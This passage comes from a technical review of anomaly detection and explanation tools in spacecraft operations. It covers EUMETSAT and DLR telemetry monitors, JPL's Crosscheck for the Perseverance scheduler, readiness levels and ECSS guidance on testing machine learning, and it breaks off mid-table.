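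The developers had already accepted some missed anomalies to reduce false alarms. Across data from SMAP and the Curiosity rover, discarding weaker detections raised precision from 48.9 to 87.5 per cent and lowered the share of anomalies found from 84.8 to 80.0 per cent. In the live system, they also set minimum scores for channels with frequent alarms, and these minimums can take into account alarms that users have rejected.

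These measures were not enough to bring the tool into regular use. Hundman and colleagues write that investigating even a couple of false positives can discourage users, and that engineers hesitated to change procedures that already worked. When the paper appeared in August 2018, the system was still a pilot, and false positives were a major obstacle to making it central to telemetry review.

### The loose thermistor

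In November 2020, a thermistor on the outside of Sentinel-3A began to give abnormal readings. The satellite rotates every two months to calibrate an instrument against the Moon. The team believes that the thermistor had come loose and that each rotation loosened it further. The change became obvious on 16 May 2022, but the nearest-neighbour detector could identify it from November 2020, 18 months earlier.

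Trollope and colleagues think an engineer who saw the flag in 2020 would probably have ignored it, even though it would count as an excellent early detection on a benchmark. The readings soon returned to their usual range and seasonal pattern, and spacecraft temperatures often rise slightly with age. Engineers might even have added the unusual winter readings to the training data as normal. The detector would then have missed similar readings later in 2021 and early in 2022, and the team would have found the fault on the same day as with traditional monitoring.

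Nobody tested this judgement about what would have happened. A team could test it by mixing the 2020 data with harmless flags, showing the mix to engineers who don't know the outcome, and giving the plots to only some of the engineers.

A more faithful explanation might not have changed the outcome. It would have correctly shown that the temperatures differed from the training data, but ageing also causes such a difference. An engineer would have needed other evidence, such as readings from nearby sensors or the dates of the rotations. If the error had grown after each rotation, a mechanical fault would have been more likely than ageing.

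Trollope and colleagues conclude that a team will act on such a flag only if it is very confident in the detector, which requires harmless flags to be very rare. The researchers therefore put a lot of effort into reducing harmless flags.

### Ageing and retraining

Many spacecraft temperatures vary with the orbit, the season and the 11-year solar cycle, and rise over the years as reflective surfaces degrade. A detector trained on the first year or two of data may flag most of the warm months in later years. Engineers can keep retraining it or stop monitoring that temperature. Automatic retraining may cause the detector to treat a fault as normal, while manual retraining is too much work.

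As a third option, EUMETSAT tried estimating the ageing effect and correcting for it before comparing old and new data. It tested this de-trending on 5,198 data points from one temperature parameter, covering about a year of orbits.

| Classification | Before de-trending | After de-trending |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 4,737 |
| Yellow | 2 | 457 |
| Orange | 1,229 | 3 |
| Red | 3,967 | 1 |
| All outliers | 5,198 | 461 |

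The report alerts the team if at least 30 per cent of the points are yellow, at least 5 per cent are orange, or any are red. After de-trending, the yellow and orange points were well below these limits, but the single red point would still have triggered an alert.

Cutting the outliers from 5,198 to 461 would remove a great deal of unnecessary work, but it does not show that the corrected detector still finds faults. A failing sensor or heater can also cause a slow temperature rise, and the correction might remove part of that rise. Adding artificial drifts of different speeds to the telemetry would show which ones the detector still catches.

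For longer periods, the team fitted a function with separate terms for ageing, the annual cycle and the solar cycle:

$$f(t)=F_{\text{ageing}}\,t^{1/a}+F_{\text{annual}}\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi t}{\lambda_{\text{annual}}}+\delta_{\text{annual}}\right)+F_{\text{solar}}\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi t}{\lambda_{\text{solar}}}+\delta_{\text{solar}}\right)+i$$

In this equation, *t* is time, the *F* terms set the size of each effect, *a* sets the shape of the ageing curve, λ is the length of a cycle, δ shifts the cycle in time and *i* is the starting value. The detector was trained on data from 2017 and tested on data from the first three months of 2024. It marked all 1,290 points red before the correction and only one afterwards, which the team confirmed as a true positive.

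This result is impressive, but the team appears to have fitted the function to the whole temperature record, including the months used for the test. In service, the function would have to predict those months from earlier data. A fair test would fit the function to data up to the end of 2023 and then apply it to 2024.

The team also tried adding simulated data to the training set. In one week, the detector flagged the regulated voltage in 43 orbits, although every reading was within its normal range. The yellow flags came from readings that were on average 0.25 millivolts lower for 3.6 per cent of an orbit. Adding a simulated week with similar small variations reduced the flags from 43 to four. The drop is unsurprising, because the team had adjusted the simulation until it resembled the flagged data, and a different week would be a better test.

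Some harmless changes are predictable from the mission schedule. When operators put Sentinel-3's ocean colour instrument into standby, its fine temperature control stops, and its temperatures remain unusual for some time after it returns to normal mode. A rule that ignores them only during standby therefore ends too early. EUMETSAT's detector gets the start and end times of operations from the team's scheduling tool, where engineers can add time for recovery. This also helps to distinguish a planned operation from a fault with similar effects, although a new fault during the ignored period could go unnoticed.

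The team gave the nearest-neighbour detector a fifth statistic, the change in the mean since the previous orbit, to catch sudden jumps within the normal seasonal range. This made the detector considerably more sensitive but also produced more flags for harmless events, so the team left the statistic switched off. The detector would have scored higher with it switched on in a test that measured only the share of anomalies found.

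### Possible debris impacts

Tiny meteoroids and debris can hit a satellite and disturb its orientation. To find these impacts, EUMETSAT checked 13 attitude-control parameters for simultaneous outliers, excluding manoeuvres and other known activities. An event counted as a candidate only if at least seven parameters were outliers in the same orbit. The event record lists the affected parameters, so an engineer can see which readings led to the alert.

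The team ran this check on telemetry from January 2017 to March 2025. It found all five suspected minor impacts that the two satellites had recorded between April 2019 and June 2024, plus nine candidates with smaller peaks. Five out of five is encouraging but statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as 55 per cent.

The nine extra candidates might be small impacts that the team had missed, or have another cause. Random coincidence is unlikely. If each parameter were an outlier in 5 per cent of orbits, independently of the others, seven or more would coincide in about one orbit in a million, and the two satellites flew fewer than 100,000 orbits in that period. But one disturbance can affect many attitude parameters, so they are not independent. Trollope and colleagues also found that outliers clustered at certain times of year, possibly because some training data did not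 cover every season.

Even the five known events are only suspected impacts, so the test shows that the detector's results match the engineers' earlier judgement but does not confirm what physically caused the events.

### Weekly reports and old alerts

The nearest-neighbour detector often flagged the start of a pattern of unusual behaviour one orbit (101 minutes) earlier than the autoencoder. This made no practical difference at EUMETSAT, where engineers would read the results weekly or monthly, although the detector might score higher for it in an algorithmic test.

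Trollope and colleagues chose weekly reports for some parameters and monthly reports for others. Daily reports could reveal a change sooner, but they would create more work, and regular false alarms could make engineers less attentive. Recognising a real change may also take more than a day of data. Checks for debris could run daily or every orbit. They did not consider outlier detection suitable for the control room at present, because staff have to respond within minutes or hours and superfluous alarms could confuse them. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how a controller would use an explanation during a shift.

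The report's layout also affected how much work it created. A summary table shows the number of outliers per parameter and highlights orbits with outliers in three or more parameters, since these outliers may have a common cause. Plots of parameters without outliers stay hidden until someone opens them. For the debris search, the table was long even for the first week of 2017, but a plot of simultaneous outliers clearly showed that week's one large spike.

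Each new autoencoder report originally replaced the last, but the engineers wanted to compare them, so the team stored the scores and thresholds beside the telemetry. This made long-term trends visible. Changing the autoencoder's settings interrupted these trends with sudden steps, and recalculating years of scores takes a lot of computing time. Trollope and colleagues therefore advise teams to change the settings as rarely as possible. Adjusting a detector every week to improve its benchmark score could make its alert history useless.

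By May 2025, EUMETSAT was using outlier detection for selected parameters in routine reports on several missions. The autoencoder was at an earlier stage. In *EUMESTAT Machine Learning Framework System and AI/ML Applications*, Casonato, Britton and Garegnani (2025) say that the platform that runs it is for proofs of concept and that operational use is still under consideration.

### ATHMoS in routine use

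DLR has used its detector, the Automated Telemetry Health Monitoring System (ATHMoS), in operations since 2022. Helmsauer, Del Moro and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Novelty Detection in Space Operations*, report that it analyses over 1,000 parameters from the radar satellites TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X. Each day, it compares the latest telemetry with past behaviour using statistics such as the mean and the largest step within a 90-minute window. ATHMoS is separate from DLR's research on causal graphs.

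A new window starts every 30 minutes, so the windows overlap. A deviation gets a high-priority flag only if three consecutive windows score above 90 per cent. This rule removes many brief false alarms but could downgrade a short-lived fault.

ATHMoS uses two models to deal with ageing. One learns from the past year and retrains weekly, and the other learns from the past month and retrains every night. If behaviour is highly unusual for the year but normal for the month, ATHMoS labels it as a trend, so engineers can see that the change is gradual rather than sudden. They cannot tell from the label whether the cause is ordinary ageing or a slow fault.

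ATHMoS flags unusual periods with coloured bands on a telemetry plot, but engineers could not always tell why it had flagged a period (Del Moro, Lesch and colleagues, *Three (now four) years into operations for a satellite health monitoring system*, 2025). The team therefore added a table that shows which statistics contributed most to each flag. Engineers can also add comments and labels, such as "eclipse" or "manoeuvre", and link a flag to an existing anomaly report, so that colleagues don't repeat an investigation.

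Schlag and colleagues expect engineers to understand the detector's statistics without special training. This is reasonable, but neither they nor Del Moro and colleagues report whether the statistics or the new table helped engineers make better or faster decisions.

Even the coloured bands can mislead engineers about when an anomaly happened. In a simple computer test, Helmsauer and colleagues inserted artificial anomalies into telemetry and found that ATHMoS, an operational tool, marked far too long a period as unusual because its smoothing method spread each anomaly over time. An engineer looking for a command or event that coincided with the anomaly could have searched the wrong hours. A different smoothing method made the bands much narrower and also removed almost all false alarms at the edges of the data.

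Operational use exposed other weaknesses with particular types of data. Counters caused false alarms at the edges of the analysed period because ATHMoS treated them like temperatures. Fuel consumption caused many more, because the total should only rise but noisy measurements make the measured total fluctuate. The developers introduced separate statistics for both types of parameter.

Engineers can mark a flag as harmless, but someone has to verify this decision before the models use it in retraining. This offers some protection against the mistake that Trollope and colleagues feared with the thermistor. Rare events remain difficult because the models need enough similar examples to learn that they are normal. In May 2025, engineers could not yet mark a supposedly normal period as anomalous, so they could correct the models' false alarms but not their missed faults. The developers planned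 to add this function.

They also collect feedback through a wiki and regular meetings. They planned to run a second copy of ATHMoS beside the operational one so that they could compare an updated version with the current one on all parameters before switching over. In December 2025, the second copy was still on the roadmap.

*ATHMoS*, a poster from that month by Helmsauer, Del Moro and Schlag, lists the two GRACE Follow-On satellites as further operational users. The poster also calls ATHMoS a success story that had detected all relevant anomalies, and a footnote adds that "there was one". ATHMoS's years of routine use are therefore much stronger evidence that a team can run and maintain a detector than that the detector reliably finds faults.

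## Explanations in daily rover planning on Mars 2020

Planners for NASA's Perseverance rover have had an explanation tool, Crosscheck, in their planning software since 2021. It explains an automated scheduler that follows written rules and does not learn from data. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover for the Mars 2020 mission, has published much more about how it tested the scheduler than about whether the explanations help planners.

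### One pass through the list

Planners for earlier Mars rovers usually gave each activity a fixed start time and a generous duration. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) reports that activities on the Curiosity rover took on average 28 per cent less time than predicted. The spare time and energy often went to waste.

Mars 2020 planners can state the limits within which an activity may run. They enter activities and constraints in a planning tool called COCPIT, and a scheduler on the ground, Copilot, turns them into a timetable. A second scheduler, the Onboard Planner, runs on the rover and uses the same core algorithm to adjust the timetable when activities finish early, run late or fail.

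The scheduler places activities one at a time, in order of priority. It does not backtrack, so it never moves or removes an activity it has already placed. Suppose a drive could start at 14:00 or 15:00, and a lower-priority photograph has to start at 14:00. If the scheduler puts the drive at 14:00, it cannot place the photograph, although a person would see at once that both fit if the drive starts at 15:00.

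JPL accepted this weakness because the rover's computer would run the scheduler several thousand times more slowly than a typical laptop. Even without backtracking, a cautious estimate for one run is 60 seconds. Copilot does not have this limit, but using a more capable scheduler on the ground would not have prepared the team to work with the one on the rover.

For each activity, the scheduler first combines seven kinds of constraint. These cover allowed start times, dependencies on other activities, equipment that only one activity can use at a time, the state the rover must be in, the states the activity changes, data volume and compatibility with radio passes. If $V_c$ is the set of start times that constraint *c* allows, the activity can start only at a time in

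$$V=\bigcap_{c}V_c$$

If *V* is empty, the activity fails. Otherwise, the scheduler tries to add the sleep and heating the activity needs. The battery charges only while the rover sleeps, because staying awake uses more power than the generator supplies. Many activities need warm motors or instruments, which take longer to heat when it is cold. The activity fails at this stage if it would drain the battery too far, draw too much power at once, make a sleeping or waking period too short, or need a heater outside its permitted hours.

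### A failed activity, step by step

*Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) describes an activity that fails because of a radio pass. The conflict and possible remedies below come from the paper, but the times and priorities are invented.

The activity lasts 30 minutes, must start between 13:00 and 13:30, and cannot run during a radio pass from 12:50 to 13:40. The pass has the highest priority, and the activity is 16th. When Copilot reaches the activity, it finds no possible start time. COCPIT marks the activity as failed and gives the planner a link to Crosscheck.

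Crosscheck first works out how early in the priority order the activity would have failed. It reruns the scheduler with the activity moved up to eighth place, and the activity still fails. It also fails in fourth and second place, but succeeds in first. The activity therefore conflicts directly with the one just before it when it is in second place, the radio pass. The planner can ignore the other 14 activities for now, since changing them could not resolve this conflict.

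Crosscheck then looks for the smallest combination of constraints that cannot all hold. It begins with each constraint alone. The start window allows 13:00 to 13:30. The radio rule allows a start up to 12:20, which is early enough to finish before the pass, or from 13:40 onwards. Each constraint leaves some start times, so Crosscheck goes on to pairs and finds that these two have none in common. In general, it is looking for a set *K* in which

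$$\bigcap_{c\in K}V_c=\varnothing\qquad\text{and}\qquad\bigcap_{c\in K\setminus\{j\}}V_c\neq\varnothing\ \text{ for every } j\in K$$

The second condition keeps irrelevant constraints out of the explanation. Seven kinds of constraint form 21 pairs and 35 groups of three. Agrawal and colleagues never needed a group of more than three in realistic plans.

The planner now sees from the failure note that the allowed start times and the radio rule do not overlap. Moving the pass, changing the radio rule, or changing the start window could fix this. Science planners cannot realistically do the first two, so they would change the window. If the latest start becomes 13:45, the activity can begin between 13:40 and 13:45, provided the rover has enough energy and heating then.

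The note can be true but incomplete. Crosscheck stops at the smallest size of combination that conflicts, so if it finds a conflicting pair and three other constraints also clash with each other, the planner learns of the second conflict only after fixing the pair. Activities further down the order may also get in the way once the first conflict is resolved. The planner has to run Copilot again to find out whether the change worked.

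Energy shortages are harder to explain because many activities contribute to them. Crosscheck lists everything that used energy before a chosen time, starting with the largest energy use. In one published example, warming the drive system used about 836,000 watt-seconds, more than half of the total shown. A planner might respond by moving the drive later in the day.

This list can mislead, which shows that explanations of rule-based systems can also be unfaithful. Suppose the rover drives in the morning and then sleeps until its battery is full, and an afternoon activity fails for lack of energy. The drive may be at the top of the list, but moving it to another day would not help, because the battery had already recovered. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the list can include activities that did not contribute, and left the correction to future work.

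### Testing the explanation by rerunning the scheduler

Faithfulness is still much easier to test here than for a learned detector. Changing only one of the twin thermistor readings produced unrealistic data, but widening a start window gives Copilot an ordinary plan. The rules also determine the expected result, so the tester can write it down before running the scheduler.

For the activity above, the note leads to these predictions:

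| Change to the plan | Start times left | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Same failure |
| Latest start moved to 13:45 | 13:40 to 13:45 | Conflict gone |
| Radio rule removed | 13:00 to 13:30 | Conflict gone |
| Data-volume limit removed | None | Same failure |

The test in the last row is needed because a note that listed every constraint as a cause would pass the two tests above it. If removing the data-volume limit resolved the failure, the note would have named the wrong constraints. The tester also has to keep the priorities fixed. JPL sets them with heuristics and then adjusts them, and a change in their order could make an activity fit for a reason unrelated to the altered constraint.

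The same method would expose the fault in the energy list. The tester could delete the morning drive, rerun the scheduler and compare the battery charge in the two runs at the time of the failure. If the charge is the same, the drive does not belong on the list.

Reruns could also check the search for the first failing step. Halving the list finds the right step only if an activity that fails in one position also fails in every later one. That usually holds, since each additional activity takes up time and energy. Agrawal and colleagues deal with one exception by leaving out a dependency until every activity that could satisfy it is in the plan. Shared heating may be another. Two activities that use the same motors can share one warm-up, so an activity that fails in fifth place for lack of energy might succeed in eighth, after the plan already includes the heating for another activity. Crosscheck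 could then report a later step than the true first one. Trying every position in a sample of plans would show how often this happens.

JPL has used this kind of test on the onboard scheduler. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines) describes a case in which activity C could run only if activity A had succeeded and activity B had finished. The testers made A fail on purpose. As they expected, the scheduler dropped C from the next schedule but kept two later activities that could run without it. To extend this test to explanations, a tester would only have to check that Crosscheck attributes C's absence to its dependency on A. The JPL papers and talks discussed here do not report a systematic test of Crosscheck's notes.

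A rerun cannot reveal a mistake in the rules themselves. If someone has entered a rule in Copilot that wrongly prevents two activities from running at the same time, every rerun will repeat the mistake, and Crosscheck will cite the incorrect rule. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) lists incorrect rules of this kind among the causes of operational incidents. Only someone who knows the hardware can catch such an error, but a note that names the rule shows them where to look.

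### When the rover departs from the ground schedule

Crosscheck explains the schedule that Copilot makes on Earth. On Mars, the Onboard Planner makes a new schedule each time the rover wakes, whenever an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than planned, and about once an hour in between. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, report between 5 and 55 scheduling runs per sol (Martian day), averaging about 16. Any of these runs can drop an activity that fitted in the schedule made on Earth, for a reason that no human planner foresaw.

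The ground simulation also relies on predicted temperatures and battery charge, according to *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025). *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mission has not reconciled its three power models. The onboard software also contains heating workarounds that users cannot see, so the rover sometimes appears to defy physics.

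Optional activities suggest how far the ground power model can differ from what the rover can do. Planners can mark an activity as optional, in which case the ground model does not count it and the rover runs it only if it has the resources. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports an informal analysis of more than 300 sols in which 96 per cent of optional activities ran successfully. Hazelrig and colleagues say that these activities tend to run even when the ground model would find too little energy. If Crosscheck attributes a failure to energy, it may therefore describe Copilot's calculation correctly but be wrong about what the rover could do. Explanations of a fault detector can have the same gap between faithfulness to the detector and correctness about the fault.

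The team has other tools for finding out what happened on Mars. A dashboard shows how the onboard schedule changed during the day, and a program called AutoRML produces a copy of the plan with the actual times. A third tool, test_gen, reruns the onboard scheduling code from the conditions recorded in flight and traces each step. The team could use it to check an explanation of an onboard failure, but Reich and Chien present it only as a diagnostic tool.

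### From landing to onboard planning

Perseverance landed on 18 February 2021. *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) reports that by March the mission was using Copilot, which included Crosscheck, in daily operations. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) explains that at first planners still fixed the activity times, and Copilot only added sleep and heating. The operations team used Crosscheck to understand this scheduler and the constraints on activities that people had timed by hand. The mission began planning with flexible times in August 2023.

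JPL began its test campaign for the Onboard Planner in October 2021, after months of operations on Mars, so the testers could adapt real plans from the rover and run them with the new scheduler in control. For the first release, Parjan and Gaines report 154 satisfied requirements, 32 groups of tests and 57 resolved anomalies. Several critical anomalies concerned heating. The team either corrected the software or introduced a workaround, such as a new operating rule. Reich and Chien give somewhat different totals in their later talk: 35 groups of tests, 182 test cases and 59 problem reports from testing, plus six incidents in flight.

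The scheduler first controlled the real rover in three short trials between May and July 2023. In the first, it ran dummy activities for about 30 minutes. The second added radio passes, sleep and heating, and the third was a full sol of real work. In August, the operations team rehearsed the whole process with a nearly identical rover on Earth, using normal staffing and deadlines.

More than 150 staff took a seven-session training course with over ten hours of material. JPL also created a temporary role, the OBP Chair, for about six months. The Chair was a specialist who understood the scheduler's behaviour and helped colleagues with the new process. Waldram says having an expert in the room helped people adapt. During this part of the rollout, planners could ask the Chair as well as consult Crosscheck, so any improvement in their plans could have come from either.

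The Onboard Planner entered primary operations on 5 October 2023. In the first release, activities could start earlier or later and take more or less time, but they stayed in order. The second release, whose main features were available by May 2024, also lets the rover reorder activities and add optional ones. JPL had set conditions for returning to the old method, such as planning for a single sol repeatedly taking eight hours or more. JPL has not needed to return to it for normal planning, apart from one pause while the Sun was between Earth and Mars and another for a software update.

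### What the record shows about the planner

By 25 September 2025, the Onboard Planner had executed 384 plans covering 656 sols, according to Chien. In that time, it ran 11,864 activities, and the rover drove 17.4 kilometres and collected eight rock cores. This is strong evidence that the planner works reliably in service, though the distance and the cores also depended on the terrain, the scientists' choices and the rover's other software.

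There is some direct evidence of higher productivity. Parjan and Gaines describe an early drive that went 70 metres further than predicted and freed a sol for other work. Chien estimates that optional activities added about 7.7 per cent to the planned ones. Both results are comparisons with predictions or plans, because there is no second Perseverance operating under the old method. At first, about 20 per cent of the saved energy went to waste because it arrived when the battery was already at its limit.

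Planning on the ground has also become faster. Waldram reports an average of 6.5 hours per planning cycle, and Hazelrig and colleagues report less than six hours for single-sol plans, about an hour less than at the rollout. The mission's goal was five hours. Many tools and procedures changed during these years, and staff gained experience, so the hour saved cannot be credited to the scheduler alone, much less to Crosscheck.

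Waldram counts 25 incident reports related to the new system between October 2023 and early 2025, out of 159 for the whole mission. The team caught far more of the problems on the ground than on the rover, and none forced a return to the old method.

### What the record shows about Crosscheck

The most specific evidence about Crosscheck predates the landing. In weekly sessions during its development, science planners created plans, ran Copilot and used Crosscheck to diagnose the failures. Agrawal and colleagues report that feedback was positive and that in most cases users could clearly tell what to change from the notes alone. They also found that terms such as "valid intervals" confused people with no background in scheduling, and that users had to know how Copilot works to understand the whole display.

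These sessions were a better test than a demonstration because people worked on real scheduler failures. But Agrawal and colleagues do not report the number of planners, failures or successful corrections, and nobody worked on the same failures without the notes.

| | Onboard Planner | Crosscheck |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 384 plans over 656 sols | In the ground system since 2021; no count of how often planners open it |
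| Time saved | Faster planning overall, with several possible causes | Not reported |
| Errors found in testing | 57 anomalies resolved for the first release | One known flaw in the energy list; no test totals |
| Better outcomes | Longer drives and additional activities | No count of corrected plans |

None of these JPL papers and talks measures whether Crosscheck helps people make better decisions. Connell and colleagues still list it in 2025 as the tool that explains failed activities, which suggests that the team finds it useful. But the scheduler's success does not show that its explanations help, because a scheduler can be productive even if nobody reads them, and human planners may have learned to fix common failures from experience.

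JPL introduced Crosscheck partly to build trust in the scheduler, but trust alone would not show that its explanations work. Connell and colleagues say that earning trust was often harder than developing the software. Waldram, however, attributes operators' trust to their getting used to constraints, developers checking the ground model, and the mission seeing real savings in time and energy. *Supporting Automation in Spacecraft Activity Planning with Simulation and Visualization* (Ramaswamy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) does report some data, but on a different prototype, which displays how a schedule might vary in execution. The preliminary results suggest that the prototype made operators more confident in the scheduler and more likely to adopt it, but do not establish that operators made better plans.

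In some cases, JPL chose to remove a problem instead of explaining it. An activity that needs heating and has little scheduling flexibility can easily drop out of the onboard schedule if the rover is colder than predicted. Hazelrig and colleagues considered it too hard to teach the whole team how the software behaves in such cases. COCPIT now adds a helper activity that wakes and warms the rover 20 minutes earlier, which uses some extra energy. This probably saves planners more work than a good explanation of the failure would, but it also adds an activity to the schedule that they did not ask for and may not understand.

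Crosscheck's benefit would be fairly easy to measure by the standards of space operations. Software logs could show how often planners open a failure note, whether they then change a constraint it names, and how many runs of Copilot they need before the activity fits. The experiment proposed for satellite timetables would also suit Crosscheck, with some planners seeing only the message that an activity has failed, and the mission has far more trained staff than most satellite teams. JPL's 2023 planning exercises to prepare for the rollout would have been a good opportunity, because a wrong answer there could not have wasted a day of the rover's time.

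## What readiness scales and space standards require

Mission teams often compare the maturity of tools by technology readiness level (TRL), a nine-step scale that NASA devised. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has its own version, ISO 16290, which ECSS (2025) lists among the documents it has adopted. Neither version includes a test for explanations, although a high TRL can look like an endorsement of everything a tool does, including its explanations.

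### What TRL 5 to 9 measure

The upper levels require evidence from increasingly realistic conditions. The table's middle column paraphrases the two versions of the scale, and the last column is an illustration.

| Level | What the evidence must show | Possible evidence for a ground-based anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The critical functions of a component work in a relevant environment | The algorithm finds known anomalies in archived telemetry |
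| 6 | A representative model or prototype works in a relevant environment | A complete prototype processes the archive through realistic interfaces |
| 7 | A representative model or prototype performs as required under operational conditions | The prototype runs on live telemetry beside the existing process |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its qualification and acceptance tests | The control centre has installed and accepted the final version |
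| 9 | The finished system has worked in a real mission | The team has used it successfully in routine monitoring |

The operational environment is the full set of conditions in which the system will work. A relevant environment includes only the conditions needed to test the critical functions. A relevant environment for a reaction wheel might be a vacuum chamber that reproduces the temperatures in orbit, and for a detector it might be real telemetry with its gaps, noise and ageing. At TRL 7, NASA asks for a demonstration in the operational environment itself, while ISO accepts ground tests that represent it. A supplier who claims TRL 7 should say which definition applies.

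The readiness level definitions do not require a test with a controller watching three spacecraft at night, although that person is also part of the operating conditions in the ordinary sense. Engineers usually think of an environment as physical and technical.

A TRL also depends on the function that the team has specified, and means little without that specification. If an explanation tool only has to display the three highest-ranked channels within ten seconds, it can reach TRL 9 even if it always ranks the wrong channels highest. If it has to help an engineer find the cause of a fault within 30 minutes, TRL 9 would require evidence from engineers.

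### A mature detector with an untested explanation

Years of daily use would support a high TRL for DLR's detector ATHMoS, for example. If DLR gave the whole product a single TRL, that rating would also cover the table of contributing statistics that the developers added later, even though it would rest largely on use of the detector without the table. This is a real risk, because years of service had not guaranteed that the coloured bands on the ATHMoS plots marked the right period.

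The gap could be wider for a separate explanation tool. Kotowski and colleagues designed ESA's explanation service to work with any compatible model through a standard interface, so a mission can add it to an existing detector. They tested it with a baseline detector called DC-VAE. Suppose a mission connects the service to a different detector that has run reliably for ten years. To produce an explanation, LIME would send this detector altered copies of the telemetry. The detector has never processed such data in service, so its ten-year record does not cover the responses the explanation depends on.

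If the explanation tool had its own technology readiness level (TRL), it would not simply take on the detector's. But the new rating would still cover only the function in the tool's specification.

### What the ECSS handbook advises

ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) gives the European space sector common guidelines on verifying and validating machine learning. It includes more than one definition of explainability. One, from the European aviation regulator, distinguishes information that makes a model understandable from information that shows a user how the system reached its result. Another defines explainability as how easily a person can understand a model, its data and its outputs. ECSS does not provide a measure for either.

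ECSS recommends starting with the simplest model that could meet the need, and favouring explainability where possible. Its examples of readable models include decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods. It advises developers to move to a more complex model only if the gain in performance justifies the loss of interpretability, and to record the models they tested and justify their choice. This advice is close to Rudin's milder policy. ECSS also accepts that performance can come first in applications that do not benefit from explainability.

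The handbook lists several methods for explaining opaque models, including LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals. ECSS warns that these methods "provide only a partial understanding" and that developers should be careful about drawing conclusions from them. This is sound advice, but developers also need a way to find out what a given explanation leaves out.

The testing chapter has no section on explainability, although its introduction announces one. It describes nine other approaches, from adding noise to simulating the memory errors that radiation causes. A table elsewhere in the handbook lists explainability as something developers can assess both when they select a model and when they test it, but the handbook does not describe how to evaluate an explanation method.

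ECSS suggests using explanation methods to test models. For example, saliency analysis can identify the inputs that caused an unexpected response. A service by Kotowski and colleagues compares a forecasting model's attributions before and after retraining to check whether someone has tampered with its training data. In their example, the original model relied on the normal signal and the retrained one on abnormal peaks, which suggested poisoned data. Such checks are useful only if the attributions are faithful. A method that fails the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues could miss a serious change in the model.

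The ECSS handbook gives a rule of thumb for a model's accuracy but no comparable rule for explanations. It suggests aiming for an F1 score above 0.9 and discarding algorithms that score below 0.8, although it stresses that the acceptable level depends on the application. By this rule, the random forests in the Maryland study would fail in seven of the eight groups of simulated flights.

### Where people appear in the handbook

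The handbook defines validation as confirming that the data, model and system completely implement the required quality properties and baseline requirements. The general ECSS definitions also apply. Under the handbook's definition, a project can validate its explanations only if it has set requirements for them.

In the ECSS handbook, people serve mostly as a benchmark or a safeguard. ECSS suggests comparing the model's performance on a task with that of domain experts. This would show whether a detector matches an experienced engineer, but not whether the engineer does better with the detector's explanations.

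People can also be part of a "safety cage", a set of rules and backup systems that block or replace a model's dangerous outputs. One option is to give a person the final decision, perhaps through a veto. ECSS gives the example of a person checking a calculated rocket launch plan for major mistakes, but does not discuss what that person needs to see or how often people catch such mistakes. A veto is of little use if its holder approves a bad plan because the explanation sounds plausible.

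ECSS expects new methods for explainability, robustness and verifiability to eventually allow AI functions to operate without a safety cage. It links this to formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model has certain properties. An explanation cannot replace such a proof, because an engineer may understand why a model fired a thruster without knowing whether it will ever fire one at the wrong time.

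For updates in service, the handbook describes "shadow deployment", in which a new algorithm runs beside the old one and the development team compares their results before going further. It also suggests monitoring computing load, input data and invalid outputs. A team could follow all this advice without checking whether the explanations had changed or whether engineers still read them.

### Advice and requirements

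The handbook gives recommendations to support ECSS standards. It does not cover category A software, the most critical category. ECSS acknowledges that space agencies have no finished standards for engineering and qualifying AI, so each project has to define its own.

In July 2026, ECSS was still offering the first issue of the handbook, from November 2024. A binding document may follow, since ECSS has listed a standard on the engineering, verification and validation of machine learning software as new or planned. ECSS also intends to publish a restructured set of standards by the end of 2026. It says the new structure will separate requirements from the means of compliance and from informative text, which should make it easier to tell what a supplier must do.

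ECSS's *Software* (2025) already covers the ground segment, to an extent each project decides when it tailors the standard, so a mission does not have to wait for the new standard. It could add its own requirement that explanations name the faulty component in a given share of test cases, and the supplier would have to demonstrate that they do.

The rules on criticality could also affect explanation tools. ECSS classifies software by how severe a failure's consequences would be and whether something else can compensate. Suppose a detector's mistake could contribute to the loss of a mission, but an approved procedure has an engineer check every diagnosis. If the procedure qualifies as compensation, the detector can drop from category B to the less critical category C. However, any software that forms part of the compensation belongs in category B. If the engineer relies on an explanation tool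 to catch the detector's mistakes, that tool arguably belongs in category B too, and would need stricter treatment than the detector it explains. The handbook does not discuss this case.

ESOC's plan for bringing AI into spacecraft operations is its Artificial Intelligence for Automation (A2I) Roadmap. According to Kotowski and colleagues, both the roadmap and the handbook describe explainability as crucial to putting AI into operation, and ESOC has made it a priority area of its automation programme. This explains why ESA has paid for catalogues and software, but it does not establish how much evidence a flight control team should demand before using an explanation.

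Further guidance is in preparation. An ESA project on verifying and validating machine learning used satellite anomaly detection as one of its three test cases. The project's team sees it as a step towards extending the handbook, and ESA's catalogue of explanation methods is also meant to contribute. Thales Alenia Space (2025) found that AMLAS, a general method for making a safety case for machine learning, addresses explainability but does not fully fit ECSS's verification, validation and review processes. The company has adapted it under the name Aerosafe. Outside the space sector, ISO/IEC (2025) published a technical specification on achieving explainability in AI systems.

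### Testing spacecraft autonomy in stages

Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, describe how to test AI that controls a spacecraft on board. They want to close a "trust gap", in which people do not trust a system because it has had too few tests, and it gets few chances to be tested because they do not trust it. Their method adds real equipment in stages. They tried it on a neural network that points a small satellite's sensor at a target while keeping it at least 45 degrees away from the Sun.

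| Stage | What it adds | Use in the case study |
|---|---|---|
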